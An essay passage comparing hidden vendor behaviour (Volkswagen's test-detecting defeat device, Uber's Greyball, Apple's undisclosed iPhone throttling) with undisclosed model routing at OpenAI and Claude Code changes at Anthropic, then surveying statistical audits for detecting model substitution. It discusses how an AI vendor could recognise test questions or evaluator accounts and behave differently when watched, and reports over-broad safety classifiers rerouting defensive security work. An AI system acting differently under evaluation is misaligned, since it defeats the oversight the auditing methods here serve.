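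The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015 and a second one, about the 3.0-litre engines, on 2 November. Volkswagen denied the same day that those engines contained any forbidden software, but Audi admitted on 19 November that they did. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx and the 3.0-litre engines up to nine times.

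Volkswagen's software sensed when a car was being tested and switched on emission controls that were inoperative in regular use, according to a briefing for the US Congress (Yacobucci, 2015). Running more of the standard laboratory tests would therefore not have exposed it. A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices.

Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States. It agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and it settled civil claims for another $1.5 billion. Earlier settlements over the two groups of cars came to $14.7 billion and $1 billion, bringing the total to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 a car. Prosecutors charged six executives and employees. Volkswagen also had to accept an independent monitor for at least three years and test its cars on the road with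 the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

### What car buyers did

In November 2015 the Volkswagen brand sold almost 25% fewer cars in the United States than a year earlier, according to CBS News' *After emissions scandal, Volkswagen's sales plunge in U.S*. The company blamed orders to stop selling its diesels. Figures in IndustryWeek's *VW's Sales Plunge 25% in November* largely support that explanation. Volkswagen sold 23,882 cars, nearly 8,000 fewer than in November 2014, when it sold 5,462 diesels. If it sold no diesels in November 2015, its sales of other cars fell by only about 2,400, or roughly 9%. The scandal may have put off those buyers, since Toyota, General Motors and Ford all sold more cars than the year before.

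Volkswagen's US sales began to recover in 2017. The brand delivered 322,900 cars in the United States in 2016, 7.6% fewer than in 2015, according to Volkswagen. Diesels had made up about a fifth of its normal US sales, so it must have replaced many of those sales with sales of petrol cars. In 2017 it sold 339,676 cars, up 5.2% according to The Auto Channel's *Volkswagen Of America December 2017 and Year 2017 Sales* (2018). That was still almost 3% below 2015, which included the first months of the scandal.

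The effect on sales was even smaller elsewhere. Volkswagen had admitted putting the software in 11 million cars worldwide, but IndustryWeek's *Despite Dieselgate, VW Sales Top New Record* (2017) reported that the whole group, including Audi, Porsche and Skoda, sold a record 10.3 million vehicles in 2016. Deliveries of the Volkswagen brand fell by 7.2% in Germany and 2.0% in Western Europe but rose by 2.8% worldwide. These totals rule out a mass departure of customers, but they do not show how many cars the company would have sold without the scandal or how far it cut prices to keep buyers.

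The scandal may also have hurt German carmakers outside the Volkswagen group. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that it made US buyers value these makers' cars $2,057 less on average, which reduced the makers' annual US sales by 34.6%. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the affected companies' sales with the change in other companies' sales over the same period. It combined this with a model of demand, which infers from people's choices how much they value different cars and how strongly they react to price, so that a loss of reputation can be expressed in money.

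That is much more than actual sales fell. BMW Group reported selling 365,204 cars in the United States in 2016, 9.7% fewer than in 2015. If the average estimate applied to BMW, the company would otherwise have sold about 558,000, an increase of 38% in one year. The comparison is imperfect because the estimate isolates the effect of reputation, and other forces could have raised BMW's sales at the same time. For example, some people who decided against a Volkswagen presumably bought a BMW. But an increase of that size is hard to believe, and the estimate could include the effects of any other setback that hit German makers in those months. The study is therefore good evidence that the harm spread, but weaker evidence of its size.

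At least part of that harm was undeserved. The BMW in the West Virginia study, Car C, met the limit on most routes. The case of Mercedes-Benz is less clear, because US authorities later accused its parent company, Daimler, of using defeat devices too, and Daimler agreed in 2020 to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Buyers in 2015 could not have known which makers had cheated. When only specialists can detect a hidden mechanism, customers have some reason to distrust similar companies, including honest ones.

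### Greyball

Uber often entered cities without the consent of local regulators. In December 2014 it began operating in Portland, Oregon, without permits. On 5 December an official from the city's transport bureau went to a concert hall and booked four Uber rides within half an hour. Each time the driver cancelled. The city described the cancellations in a sworn statement when it sued Uber that month, but officials didn't learn the reason for them until more than two years later.

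In March 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that Uber used a software tool called Greyball to identify particular users and show them a false version of the app. These users might see "ghost cars" that did not exist, or a message that no cars were available. Uber had used Greyball to avoid officials in Portland, Boston and Las Vegas, and in countries including France, Australia, China and South Korea.

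Gizmodo summarised how Uber reportedly found the people it wanted to avoid. It drew digital boundaries around areas where it expected investigators and flagged people who repeatedly opened and closed the app there. It also traced users' credit card details and searched their social media accounts. City officials had small budgets and often bought the cheapest phones as separate devices for their inspections, so Uber's employees looked up the device numbers of the cheapest models in local shops.

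None of these signs proves that someone is an inspector, since a passenger who works near a government office, owns a cheap phone and often checks ride prices could look much like one. A passenger flagged by mistake would have seen an app that seemed to work and a city that seemed short of cars.

Uber acknowledged Greyball and promised to stop using it against regulators. Fortune (2017) reported in May that Uber said it had created the tool to check ride requests, prevent fraud and protect drivers. By then, the US Department of Justice had begun a criminal investigation. Greyball was part of a wider programme called VTOS ("violation of terms of service"), which Uber had set up to exclude people it thought were using or targeting its service improperly. Uber's general counsel had approved Greyball.

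### What Portland and London did

Portland's mayor ordered an investigation within two weeks of the disclosure. According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber first gave an incomplete reply, then said it had tagged 17 accounts between 5 and 19 December 2014. The bureau identified 16 of them as belonging to government officials. Three of the tagged riders had tried to get a ride, and Uber had denied them 29 times. Uber removed the tags on 24 April 2015, when a trial period for legal ride-hailing began. The city's rules for that trial forbade companies to block officials from their apps, almost two years before the Greyball disclosure.

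It was harder to establish whether Uber had stopped. To test this, the bureau compared its two kinds of inspection. In the city, officers pose as passengers and book through the app, so a company that recognised them could send its best drivers. At the airport, they walk up to cars in a waiting area, and the app gives the company no warning. If Uber or its competitor Lyft had been choosing drivers for inspectors, drivers in the city should have done better than those at the airport. The bureau found no marked difference in how often or why drivers failed, and the two groups were similar in age and length of service.

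The comparison is clever, but it lacked Uber's driver ratings. These matter because a company that wanted to impress inspectors would probably have chosen drivers with high ratings. Uber said it kept no historical record of ratings, while Lyft supplied its own. The bureau also searched passengers' complaints for a pattern of cancelled rides and found none. That is weak evidence, because people who see no cars on a map are unlikely to report it to the city. The bureau cautioned that "it is inherently difficult to prove a negative".

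It also sent a survey to 60 other American agencies. Of the 17 that replied, seven had suspected that a ride-hailing company was using software to block or delay officials, and four said they had evidence. One of the four had only an impression that drivers took twice as long to arrive for undercover inspectors.

Portland ended its investigation of Uber in September 2017 without finding further wrongdoing, according to Willamette Week's *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber* (2017). The bureau had recommended explicit fines, suspensions or loss of permits for companies that tried to deceive officials. It had also written that Uber "has sullied its own reputation". Fortune (2017) quoted that remark, along with Uber's statement that it was pleased the matter was closed.

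Transport for London, which licenses the city's taxis and private-hire companies, went further and refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017, although nobody had shown that Uber used Greyball against officials there. One of its four grounds was the way Uber had explained its use of Greyball in London. The others concerned the reporting of serious crimes, drivers' medical certificates and checks of their criminal records. Uber replied that it had never used the tool in Britain for the purposes the authority had cited. It appealed and kept operating while the appeal was pending. At the hearing in June 2018 Uber conceded that the refusal had been justified at the time, and a magistrate granted it a 15-month licence because of changes the company had made since.

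Portland and London placed the burden of proof differently. Portland looked for evidence that Uber was still deceiving its inspectors and closed the case when it found none. Transport for London asked whether Uber was fit to hold a licence, and it could count an unsatisfactory explanation against the company without proving that anyone had switched on the tool. London's approach makes more sense when only the vendor can see what its software does, but it risks punishing a company for something that never happened.

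### Built to deceive, or turned to deception

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to pass a test that the cars would otherwise have failed, and it had no legitimate use. Uber's Greyball had a plausible one, which was to protect drivers from people who summoned them in order to rob them. A false map can keep a robber away without revealing that Uber has noticed anything, and it works just as well on an inspector. To use Greyball against officials, Uber mainly had to add them to the list. It could do this without abandoning the tool's stated purpose, because a company that considers a city's rules illegitimate can easily decide that inspectors are "targeting its service improperly".

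Uber's figures for two weeks in Portland show that it used Greyball almost entirely on officials. At most one person it tagged was not a known official, so at most one tag could have been meant to protect drivers from criminals. The figures don't show how Uber used Greyball elsewhere.

An auditor who could read and understand Volkswagen's engine software would have found that the pollution controls depended on the official test schedules, for no good reason. Uber's Greyball code, by contrast, might have looked like an ordinary system for blocking fraudsters. To discover the abuse, an auditor would have needed to see the list of targets, the reason for adding each one and the names of the employees who could add them. A review at launch would not have been enough, because Uber could add new targets at any time.

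Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested, so regulators could get a true result by driving the car in ways Volkswagen had not foreseen. Uber identified the inspectors themselves, and a realistic test does not help if an inspector's phone or credit card reveals who they are. Regulators then have to make their testers look like ordinary customers, which is difficult, as Uber's search for cheap phones shows. Otherwise, they have to reach the service by a route the vendor doesn't control, as Portland's officers did at the airport.

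An AI company could do both. It receives the full text of every request, so it could recognise well-known test questions, as Cai and colleagues warned, and it usually knows which account sent them and who pays for that account. The airport method has no obvious equivalent for a model that runs only on the vendor's servers, which strengthens the case for giving outside evaluators access inside the company. Testing from ordinary-looking accounts would also help, but the company could easily mistake an evaluator who sends thousands of similar prompts from several accounts for someone distilling the model.

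## Apple's undisclosed slowing of iPhones with worn batteries

In January 2017 Apple changed iOS, the iPhone's operating system, so that phones with worn batteries would slow down under heavy demand instead of switching off. Apple had a defensible purpose, whereas Volkswagen and Uber hid software that inspectors would have objected to. Many owners might have agreed to the slowing if Apple had asked them, but Apple did not disclose it for eleven months. The resulting settlements and fines came to more than $450 million.

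### Why a worn battery can shut a phone down

A battery's voltage drops when a device draws current from it. Roughly, the voltage that reaches the phone is

V = V₀ − I × R

where V₀ is the battery's voltage at rest, I is the current and R is the battery's internal resistance. V₀ falls as the battery empties, while R rises with age and in the cold. A new battery can supply the short bursts of current that a busy processor needs. In a worn battery, the same burst can push the voltage below the minimum that some components require, and the phone switches off even though the battery still holds plenty of charge. Poole (2018), in *iPhone Performances and their Batteries*, a presentation to Canada's parliament, noted that the iPhone 6s would shut down with 30% remaining.

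Apple had known about the shutdowns since early 2016, according to the Italian competition authority, AGCM (2018), which inspected the company's Italian offices. The problem grew worse that September, when Apple released iOS 10 alongside the iPhone 7. Apple offered the new system to owners of the iPhone 6 and 6s, which had smaller batteries, without warning them that it needed more power. Repairs for shutdowns and other battery problems on these phones rose from about 2,500 in August to more than 4,000 in September. The authority found a sharp rise even after excluding 6s batteries with a manufacturing fault, which Apple replaced free of charge.

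Software can limit the current that a phone draws, though it can't lower the battery's resistance. MacRumors' *What to Know About Apple Slowing Down iPhones to Prevent Unexpected Shutdowns* (2018) explains that, from version 10.2.1, iOS checked the phone's temperature, remaining charge and battery impedance (resistance to the flow of current). If these pointed to a risk of shutdown, iOS capped the speed of the main processor and the graphics chip. Apps could then take longer to open and scrolling could become jerky. In more extreme cases, the phone also dimmed its screen, lowered its speaker volume or turned off the camera flash.

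Apple told the Italian authority that shutdowns fell by more than 80% on the iPhone 6s and more than 70% on the iPhone 6 among users who had experienced them. These are Apple's own figures, but they suggest a large benefit, since a slowed phone can still make calls. In December 2017 Apple extended the limit to the iPhone 7 with iOS 11.2.

### What Apple told owners about the update

In its first notice for iOS 10.2.1, in January 2017, Apple mentioned only bug fixes and better security. In February it added that the update improved power management during peak workloads to avoid unexpected shutdowns. That was true, but owners could not have learned from it that their phones might become slower. AGCM found no warning in Apple's instructions to repair technicians either, so an owner who took a slow phone to a shop might not have got the right explanation.

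Owners also had little choice about updating. They could postpone an update but not refuse it permanently, and Apple repeated the request up to five times a month. The authority calculated that someone who declined every new version between September 2016 and January 2018 would have received about 70 requests. Owners who installed an update could not return to the earlier version.

### How benchmark scores revealed the limit

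John Poole founded Primate Labs, the Canadian company that makes Geekbench, an app that measures processor speed. In September 2017 Geekbench users began to complain of slow iPhones, but the company could not find a cause or reproduce the problem. In December a Reddit user called TeckFire provided the clue. WHYY's *Apple says it slows older iPhones to save their battery life* reports that TeckFire had replaced the battery of an iPhone 6s and seen its speed recover.

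Geekbench uploads its users' results to a shared database, so Poole could check whether other phones showed the same pattern. In a post for Geekbench (2017), he used about 120,000 results to plot the scores of the iPhone 6s and iPhone 7 under successive versions of iOS. He left out phones in low-power mode, which slows a phone at its owner's request. He used kernel density plots, which are smoothed histograms where a peak marks a score that many phones share.

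Under iOS 10.2.0, iPhone 6s scores had a single peak around the average. Under 10.2.1, there were also four smaller peaks at lower scores. Poole reasoned that battery wear alone could not explain such an abrupt difference between two versions, so Apple must have changed the software. The separate peaks also fit software that caps the processor at a few set speeds, since gradual wear alone would more likely have spread the scores smoothly.

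The iPhone 7's scores had looked the same under iOS 10.2.0, 10.2.1 and 11.1.2, but under 11.2.0 they began to resemble those of the 6s under 10.2.1. The pattern appeared in each model with a particular update, which would be a strange coincidence if ageing batteries were the only cause.

Poole could not work out from these scores what share of all iPhones Apple had slowed, because people may be more likely to run a speed test when their phone seems slow. Poole also could not tell from the scores why Apple had done it, and relied on another Reddit user's suggestion that the company was trying to prevent shutdowns. But the scores were good evidence of a change, and Poole found it without reading any of Apple's code. Statistical tests of AI services also look for changes across many outputs. Poole's method depended on Apple treating Geekbench like any other demanding app. If iOS had lifted the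 limit whenever Geekbench ran, much as Volkswagen's software turned on the pollution controls during a test, the scores would have looked normal.

### The apology and the new settings

Apple confirmed the slowing on 20 December 2017. It said it wanted to deliver "the best experience for customers", including overall performance and a longer life for their devices, in a statement quoted in *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone. Here's Why* (Gray, 2017). Eight days later, Apple published a letter apologising to customers who felt it had let them down, but denied ever deliberately shortening a product's life or making one worse to sell upgrades. Business Insider's *Apple apologizes for slowing down iPhones with older batteries* reprinted the letter in full.

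Apple also cut the price of an out-of-warranty battery replacement from $79 to $29 until the end of 2018 for the iPhone 6 and later, and promised to show owners whether their battery was affecting performance. MacRumors' *Apple to Offer $29 iPhone Battery Replacements* (2017) reports that, according to Apple, customers began complaining of slowness in autumn 2017 and the company at first suspected the latest update and minor bugs. The Italian authority objected that the slowing had begun in January or February. Apple was hardly more open with its shop staff. In an internal newsletter in January 2018, it told them to avoid, above all, existential discussions of how and why it had happened.

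Apple added the promised settings in iOS 11.3 in early 2018. A new battery screen showed how much charge the battery could hold compared with a new one, and whether it could still supply enough power for the phone to run at full speed. If the battery was badly worn, the screen suggested replacing it.

According to iMore's *iPhone Slow*, the update also returned slowed phones to full speed, and iOS would limit them again only after another unexpected shutdown. The battery screen then displayed a notice that the phone had shut down because the battery could not deliver enough power, and that iOS had applied performance management to prevent another shutdown. Owners could disable the limit through a link beside the notice. This restored full speed but risked another shutdown, which would turn the limit on again.

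The message came close to notice at the point of use, though owners had to open the settings to see it. It linked the slowness to the battery, which was what owners most needed to know, but did not show how much slower the phone had become. Owners also could not choose a milder limit.

### Two European fines and two American settlements

In October 2018 Italy's competition authority, AGCM, imposed two €5 million fines on Apple, each the legal maximum. According to AGCM's *Apple and Samsung fined for software updates that have caused serious troubles* (2018), the first was for pressing owners to install updates without adequate information or an effective way to restore their phones. The authority treated this as a breach of professional diligence and as both a misleading and an aggressive commercial practice. The second was for failing to explain how long batteries last and how to look after,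 check and replace them. The €10 million total was small for Apple, whose worldwide revenue the authority put at about €192 billion a year, or roughly €10 million every 27 minutes. A court rejected Apple's appeal two years later, according to iSpazio.

Apple had tried to end the Italian case by offering commitments, including better battery information and a performance limit that was off by default. The authority refused them in April 2018, in part because they would not make up for the harm consumers had already suffered. The new settings helped owners only from then on, so anyone who had already replaced a slow phone did not benefit.

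The French case began with a complaint from a campaign group, Halt Planned Obsolescence. In February 2020 Apple agreed with the public prosecutor to pay €25 million for a "misleading commercial practice by omission" (iMore, *Apple fined 25 million euros in France for slowing down older iPhones*), because it had not told owners that iOS 10.2.1 and 11.2 could slow their phones. The settlement did not find that Apple had shortened its phones' lives to sell new ones. Apple also had to publish a statement on its website for a month. The deal spared it a public trial (Fortune, 2020).

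Customers in the United States filed dozens of lawsuits, which the courts combined. According to the Ninth Circuit's *In re Apple Inc. Device Performance Litigation* (2022), the trial judge dismissed the claims about defective batteries but allowed those about the updates to go forward. These included claims under federal and Californian computer fraud laws, and a claim of trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's movable property. The plaintiffs argued that Apple had intruded on their phones, so it could be liable for what its software did to the phones as well as for what it had failed to say.

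Apple settled in 2020 for between $310 million and $500 million, depending on the number of valid claims. It planned to pay $25 per phone, but people filed only about 3.3 million claims, so the minimum applied and each successful claimant stood to receive about $128 before legal fees. Claimants had to swear that their phone had slowed down while running the relevant software before 21 December 2017, the day after Apple's admission. The appeal court set aside the settlement's approval in September 2022 because the trial judge had wrongly presumed that it was fair. Mealey's *Settlement Of At Least $310M Again Approved In Apple Performance-Throttling Suit* (2023) reported that the judge approved the settlement again in early 2023.

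Separately, in November 2020, Apple agreed to pay $113 million to 33 states and the District of Columbia, which had investigated it under their laws against unfair and deceptive practices. California alleged that Apple had presented the updates as improving power management when they actually reduced performance, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (2020). Apple admitted no wrongdoing.

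The Superior Court of New Jersey's *Final Consent Judgment*, one of the parallel state judgments, required Apple to maintain a clear web page about batteries and performance management for three years, and to keep battery information in the phone's settings. If a later update materially changed the effect of performance management, Apple had to say so in the installation notes. The judgment also required Apple to make sure shop staff could explain all this, but did not forbid it to slow phones.

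### Repairs, upgrades and customers who stayed

Apple has not published a total for the batteries it replaced at the reduced price, but the Italian case includes figures on repairs outside the warranty. Until October 2017, when owners of some iPhone 6-series models paid to have a battery problem fixed, Apple replaced only the battery in fewer than half of cases and the whole phone in the rest. After the December announcement, the share of battery-only replacements rose to about 95%. One customer whose phone kept shutting down had complained of a €350 repair quote, while a new battery now cost €29.

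The announcement can't explain the whole change. The share of battery-only repairs had begun to rise earlier for some models, and Apple had given its shops a new battery test in March 2017. The low price must also have attracted owners, whatever they thought about the secrecy. But the size of the change suggests many people had been buying new phones when a new battery would have been enough.

The Tennessee Attorney General's *AG Slatery Announces $113 Million Settlement with Apple over iPhone Throttling* (2020) alleged that Apple had profited by selling new iPhones to people whose old ones it had slowed. Apple had a motive, since the documents that AGCM collected show that its sales plans relied increasingly on existing customers upgrading. The documents don't prove that Apple introduced the limit for that reason, and the limit reduced shutdowns, which would also have driven people to buy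 new phones. The secrecy probably helped sales more than the limit itself did, because people whose phones shut down with charge left would suspect the battery, while people whose phones slowed would just think they were old. Poole predicted in his original post that users would think "my phone is slow so I should replace it".

None of this is evidence that customers left Apple in large numbers. The authority put brand loyalty at around 70% and noted that customers who switched to another maker could have trouble moving their music and other files. An angry owner might therefore have bought another iPhone anyway, so continued sales would be weak evidence that customers had forgiven the company.

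### The slowing or the silence

Most of the official responses treated Apple's failure to disclose the slowing as the main wrong. France penalised Apple for not telling owners, and the American states required disclosure but let the slowing continue. The class settlement covered only slowing before Apple admitted it, though that cut-off was a compromise between the parties, not a court ruling. Disclosure would have prevented much of the harm, because owners who knew the cause could have replaced the battery.

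The Italian decision is harder to attribute to nondisclosure alone. Apple had pressed people to install updates they could not reverse and had decided for them that a slower phone was better than one that might shut down. Many would have agreed, but someone who mostly used the phone near a charger might not have. A fuller update notice would have told that person about the trade-off without giving them a way to avoid it. The later option to disable the limit was a better remedy than a web page alone because it let users choose.

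The feature remained useful after Apple disclosed it. Apple extended the performance limit to the iPhone 8 and iPhone X later in 2018. MacRumors' *All iPhone 11 Models Feature New Dynamic Performance Management System* (2019) describes a more advanced version for the iPhone 11 as automatic and always on, so users apparently could no longer turn it off, though Apple still disclosed it. Apple now also offers Adaptive Power, which can reduce performance to make a charge last longer. Apple's *Use Adaptive Power to extend the battery life of your iPhone* explains what the feature does and which models have it on by default.

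Giving owners a choice had a drawback, because after iOS 11.3 a phone with a worn battery had to shut down unexpectedly at least once before the performance limit returned. But telling owners about the limit did not make it less effective, because a battery's voltage does not depend on what its owner knows. Vendors can't assume that an anti-abuse feature will work as well once they disclose it.

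## Unannounced changes of model and effort at OpenAI and Anthropic

Poole could detect Apple's changes because each arrived in a numbered version of iOS, and thousands of owners had tested their phones under each version. ChatGPT and Claude run on their vendors' computers, so a vendor can change the model between one message and the next without releasing anything outsiders could examine. OpenAI deliberately switched some requests to a different model in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic kept the same models in Claude Code but changed their settings and instructions, partly on purpose and partly by mistake.

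### ChatGPT and sensitive conversations

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, a system that decides which model answers a request. According to Fortune (2025), both the launch post and the system card described how the router switched to deeper reasoning when a question needed it. In early September, OpenAI also announced routing to protect users in "acute distress".

On 27 September, users reported on X that ChatGPT was passing some of their messages to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a critical user called lex-au, cites telemetry as the evidence. Many of those who objected had chosen GPT-4o, an older model whose manner they preferred. A paying subscriber complained in a post on OpenAI's forum, *There's been no official announcement, no consent*, of getting GPT-5 in the vast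 majority of conversations with GPT-4o selected.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system that could switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The Decoder pointed out that "sensitive and emotional topics" was a much broader trigger than acute distress.

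Telling users about a change only when they ask is a poor substitute for notifying them. Because the router judged each message separately, a user would have had to ask after every reply. Cai and colleagues had also found that asking is unreliable.

Accounts differ on what else users could see. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* found it unclear when the switches happened and noted that users could not turn them off. But the subscriber who complained on the forum had seen "GPT-5" listed under the replies. Another forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, quotes OpenAI explaining a "Used GPT-5" note by saying that ChatGPT routed some sensitive conversations to other models. With that explanation, the label amounts to notice at the point of use, but the posts don't show when OpenAI introduced it or whether every user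 had it.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for routing some conversations to a different model. In the same thread, one participant argued that GPT-4o had encouraged some people's dangerous delusions and that OpenAI had worked to make GPT-5 less sycophantic. That is a reason to change the model, but not to conceal the change. A small label could prompt some users to reword a message until they got GPT-4o back, which would weaken the safeguard a little. But without one, people who had never been in distress could no longer tell which model they were using.

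### Codex and suspected cybersecurity work

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first launch the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported unusually tight controls and a delay before developers got full access. One safeguard was a classifier that looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and moved flagged requests to the less capable GPT-5.2.

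A week after the launch, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found the model listed in the response as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". The log appears in a Hacker News post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user pasted what appears to be the company's own text about the rerouting. According to this text, OpenAI planned to add notifications to all versions of Codex, and affected users could regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI had therefore started rerouting people before it had built a way to tell them. API customers were due to get an error with the code "cyber_policy" instead, which would interrupt their work but could not be mistaken for an answer from the model they chose.

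OpenAI had added the notices by the end of April. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, describes a notice inside the product and the model name in the response logs. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute everything an account sent until the user was verified or the restriction lapsed. OpenAI kept the rerouting after adding the notice, so it evidently did not think the safeguard depended on secrecy.

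The notice did not make the classifier more accurate. In July, Vaughan (2026) listed continuing complaints about blocked government work and interruptions to routine maintenance of local projects. One user called the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive security. Defenders use much of the same vocabulary as attackers, so they are especially likely to trigger false positives. As a remedy, OpenAI offered its Trusted Access programme, which gives verified professionals a less sensitive classifier and a more permissive model, but users who don't know about the rerouting have no reason to apply.

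### Three changes to Claude Code

Users began to complain in early March 2026 that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Date | Change | Deliberate or a bug | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Deliberate | Reversed 7 April |
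| 26 March | Old reasoning removed from sessions idle for over an hour | Deliberate, but a bug repeated the removal every turn | Fixed 10 April |
| 16 April | System prompt limited the length of the model's messages | Deliberate, with an unexpected loss of quality | Reversed 20 April |

Reasoning effort controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits, so it made medium the default. It disclosed the change and the reason for it in a dialog inside the product. Users could switch back with a command, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Anthropic restored the higher setting after enough customers said they preferred better answers to faster ones.

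The second change came closest to a hidden fault. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. To make idle sessions cheaper and faster to resume, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again on every later turn. The model kept working but lost track of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up users' allowances faster, because the altered conversations no longer matched the copies Anthropic had stored to save computation.

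The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. An unrelated display change also suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

In the third change, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final reply. Anthropic wanted to make the new Opus 4.7 less wordy. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Someone who compared successive system prompts, as Zechner had done, might have found the new instruction, but would have needed a large test to measure its effect on code quality.

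Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of these three changes only in a narrow sense. The models stayed the same, but Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse answers for greater speed. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the invisible limits on AI development work that Anthropic later announced for Claude Fable 5.

The 3% figure comes from Anthropic's own tests. The company says users who posted specific, reproducible examples helped it find the faults, but it gives no measurements from those users. It admits that it initially found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

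Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April. It promised to have more of its staff use the same version as customers, to test every change to the system prompt on each model, and to introduce changes gradually if they might reduce quality. It also opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

### Repeating a fixed test set

The simplest way to check for a decline is to give the service the same tasks before and after a suspected change and count the successes. Suppose an agent used to complete 80% of a set of coding tasks and now completes 70%. For independent trials, the number needed on each side is approximately

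n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that the test would raise a false alarm in 5% of cases if nothing had changed. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real drop of this size. With rates of 0.8 and 0.7,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

so the user needs about 290 trials before the change and another 290 after it. A developer who tries 20 tasks on each side might see 16 successes and then 14, but chance alone often produces a difference that large.

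At ten comparable tasks a day, 290 trials take 29 days. The Claude Code bug lasted 15 days and the length limit lasted four, so both would have ended before the developer finished. The developer would also have needed to start before the change, when there was no reason to suspect anything. Smaller declines take many more trials to detect. If Anthropic's 3% drop meant a fall from 80% to 77%, the same formula gives about 2,900 trials in each period. Using identical tasks in both periods can reduce the number of trials needed, because differences in difficulty then matter less.

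Large differences can be detected with few questions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that claim to provide models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service but about 37% through the three resellers tested. By the same formula, roughly 14 questions through the official service and 14 through a reseller would be enough to detect a gap that wide. In a separate check, 11 of the 24 reseller endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) failed to match the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of substitution, but not as proof of the resellers' intent.

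A fixed test set is poor at distinguishing a model from a closely related substitute. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 78.2% on a standard knowledge test, while a compressed copy scored 77.8%. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can also blame a slightly low score on a difference in that setting.

### Comparing samples of outputs

An auditor can get more from each answer by comparing its wording instead of only marking it right or wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected many answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from a commercial service. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same word fragment (or, for the commercial services, the same character). They then calculated

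D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

where S(A, A) is the average similarity within the trusted sample, S(B, B) the average within the service's sample, and S(A, B) the average between the two. If both samples come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be chance, the auditor can mix the answers, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate D many times.

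With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as compression. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each, and 11 did not match the weights Meta had released. Perplexity failed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

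A mismatch may result from the provider's settings alone, and a dishonest provider may still produce a match. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed copy of a model with answers from the genuine one, and the test detected the substitution no better than chance when the copy supplied only 20% of the answers.

Later methods are designed to detect this kind of occasional substitution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that takes one answer per prompt and ranks it against answers from a local copy. This avoids repeating prompts, which could reveal the audit. But when *API-TAIL* adjusted both this test and Gao and colleagues' test to allow for honest differences in settings, neither detected a 10% substitution in 200 short answers. API-TAIL's own method also performed poorly when the substitute was the previous release of the same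 model, detecting one such substitution 33% of the time with 200 short answers and 62% with 400.

### Comparing token probabilities

Before a model produces each token (a word or word fragment), it calculates a probability for every possible token. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A small change to the model can shift these probabilities even when the answer stays the same, so they reveal far more than the chosen token does.

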